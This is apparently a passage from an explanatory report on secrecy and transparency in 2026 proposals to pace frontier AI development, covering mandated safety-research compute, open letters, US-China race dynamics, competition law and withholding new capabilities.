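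If labs were required to publish only their "safety research", each lab would decide which techniques counted, and commercial interest would influence its decision. To avoid this, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes that the government require labs to spend a minimum share of their computing power, eventually perhaps 25%, on safety research, and to publish the results and nearly all the code. Auditors would not have to decide whether an experiment improved safety or capability. A lab that used this computing power to make its models more capable would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try.

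The drawback is that a lab won't use its best code in experiments if it has to publish that code. It might then do its safety research on older systems that behave differently from the ones it is worried about. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with about 5% of computing power and allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. It also considers an alternative in which the research stays private and auditors estimate how much it helps the lab build stronger models. That would protect more secrets, but the auditors would have to make the difficult judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

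### Secrecy in the 2026 debate about pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the speed of AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it. People who think AI should advance more slowly disagree about how much labs should keep secret.

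The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that Amodei, in his September essay, asks the United States to slow down and increase its lead over China at the same time. The newspaper contrasts this with a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two developers. The results suggest that when the leader is willing to pause and the follower isn't, the follower stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, a leader may gain more by showing a rival its evidence of danger than by hiding its methods. The newspaper counts three paragraphs about chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

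China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's government has its own reasons to say so, but tighter secrecy does make any agreement harder to check. From outside, a data centre training a stronger model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

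Kokotajlo and his colleagues proposed a far more open plan before Amodei's essay appeared. *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "total research transparency", under which the public could immediately see almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs. This is part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until around 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that serve customers would stay private, and the expected benefits are faster safety research, the exposure of dangerous practices and easier enforcement.

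This plan goes well beyond what Kokotajlo asked for in 2025, because it includes the recipes. It relies on controlling how much compute developers can use for training, rather than on stopping methods from spreading. Without such controls it would be reckless, since anyone outside the agreement with enough chips could use everything the participants had published. But under a working agreement, both labs and thieves would gain much less from a secret method.

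Secrecy also hinders less ambitious plans. Holland & Knight warn that labs that agree to slow down together have to discuss their development plans, which could break competition law and expose trade secrets. Amodei wants the government to make such coordination legally possible, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, even the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit are not getting the full access an employee has, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide.

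Elon Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *America First*, an essay that calls its own argument speculation, adds that withholding them could slow foreign developers of open models while American labs continued to advance internally. Trailing developers would have no new product to distil or learn from, but the public would also know less about what the labs had built, a situation Kokotajlo warns against. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would reduce this secrecy by letting labs use an AI model in their own AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier, so the public would probably get to use a model before it helped build the next one.
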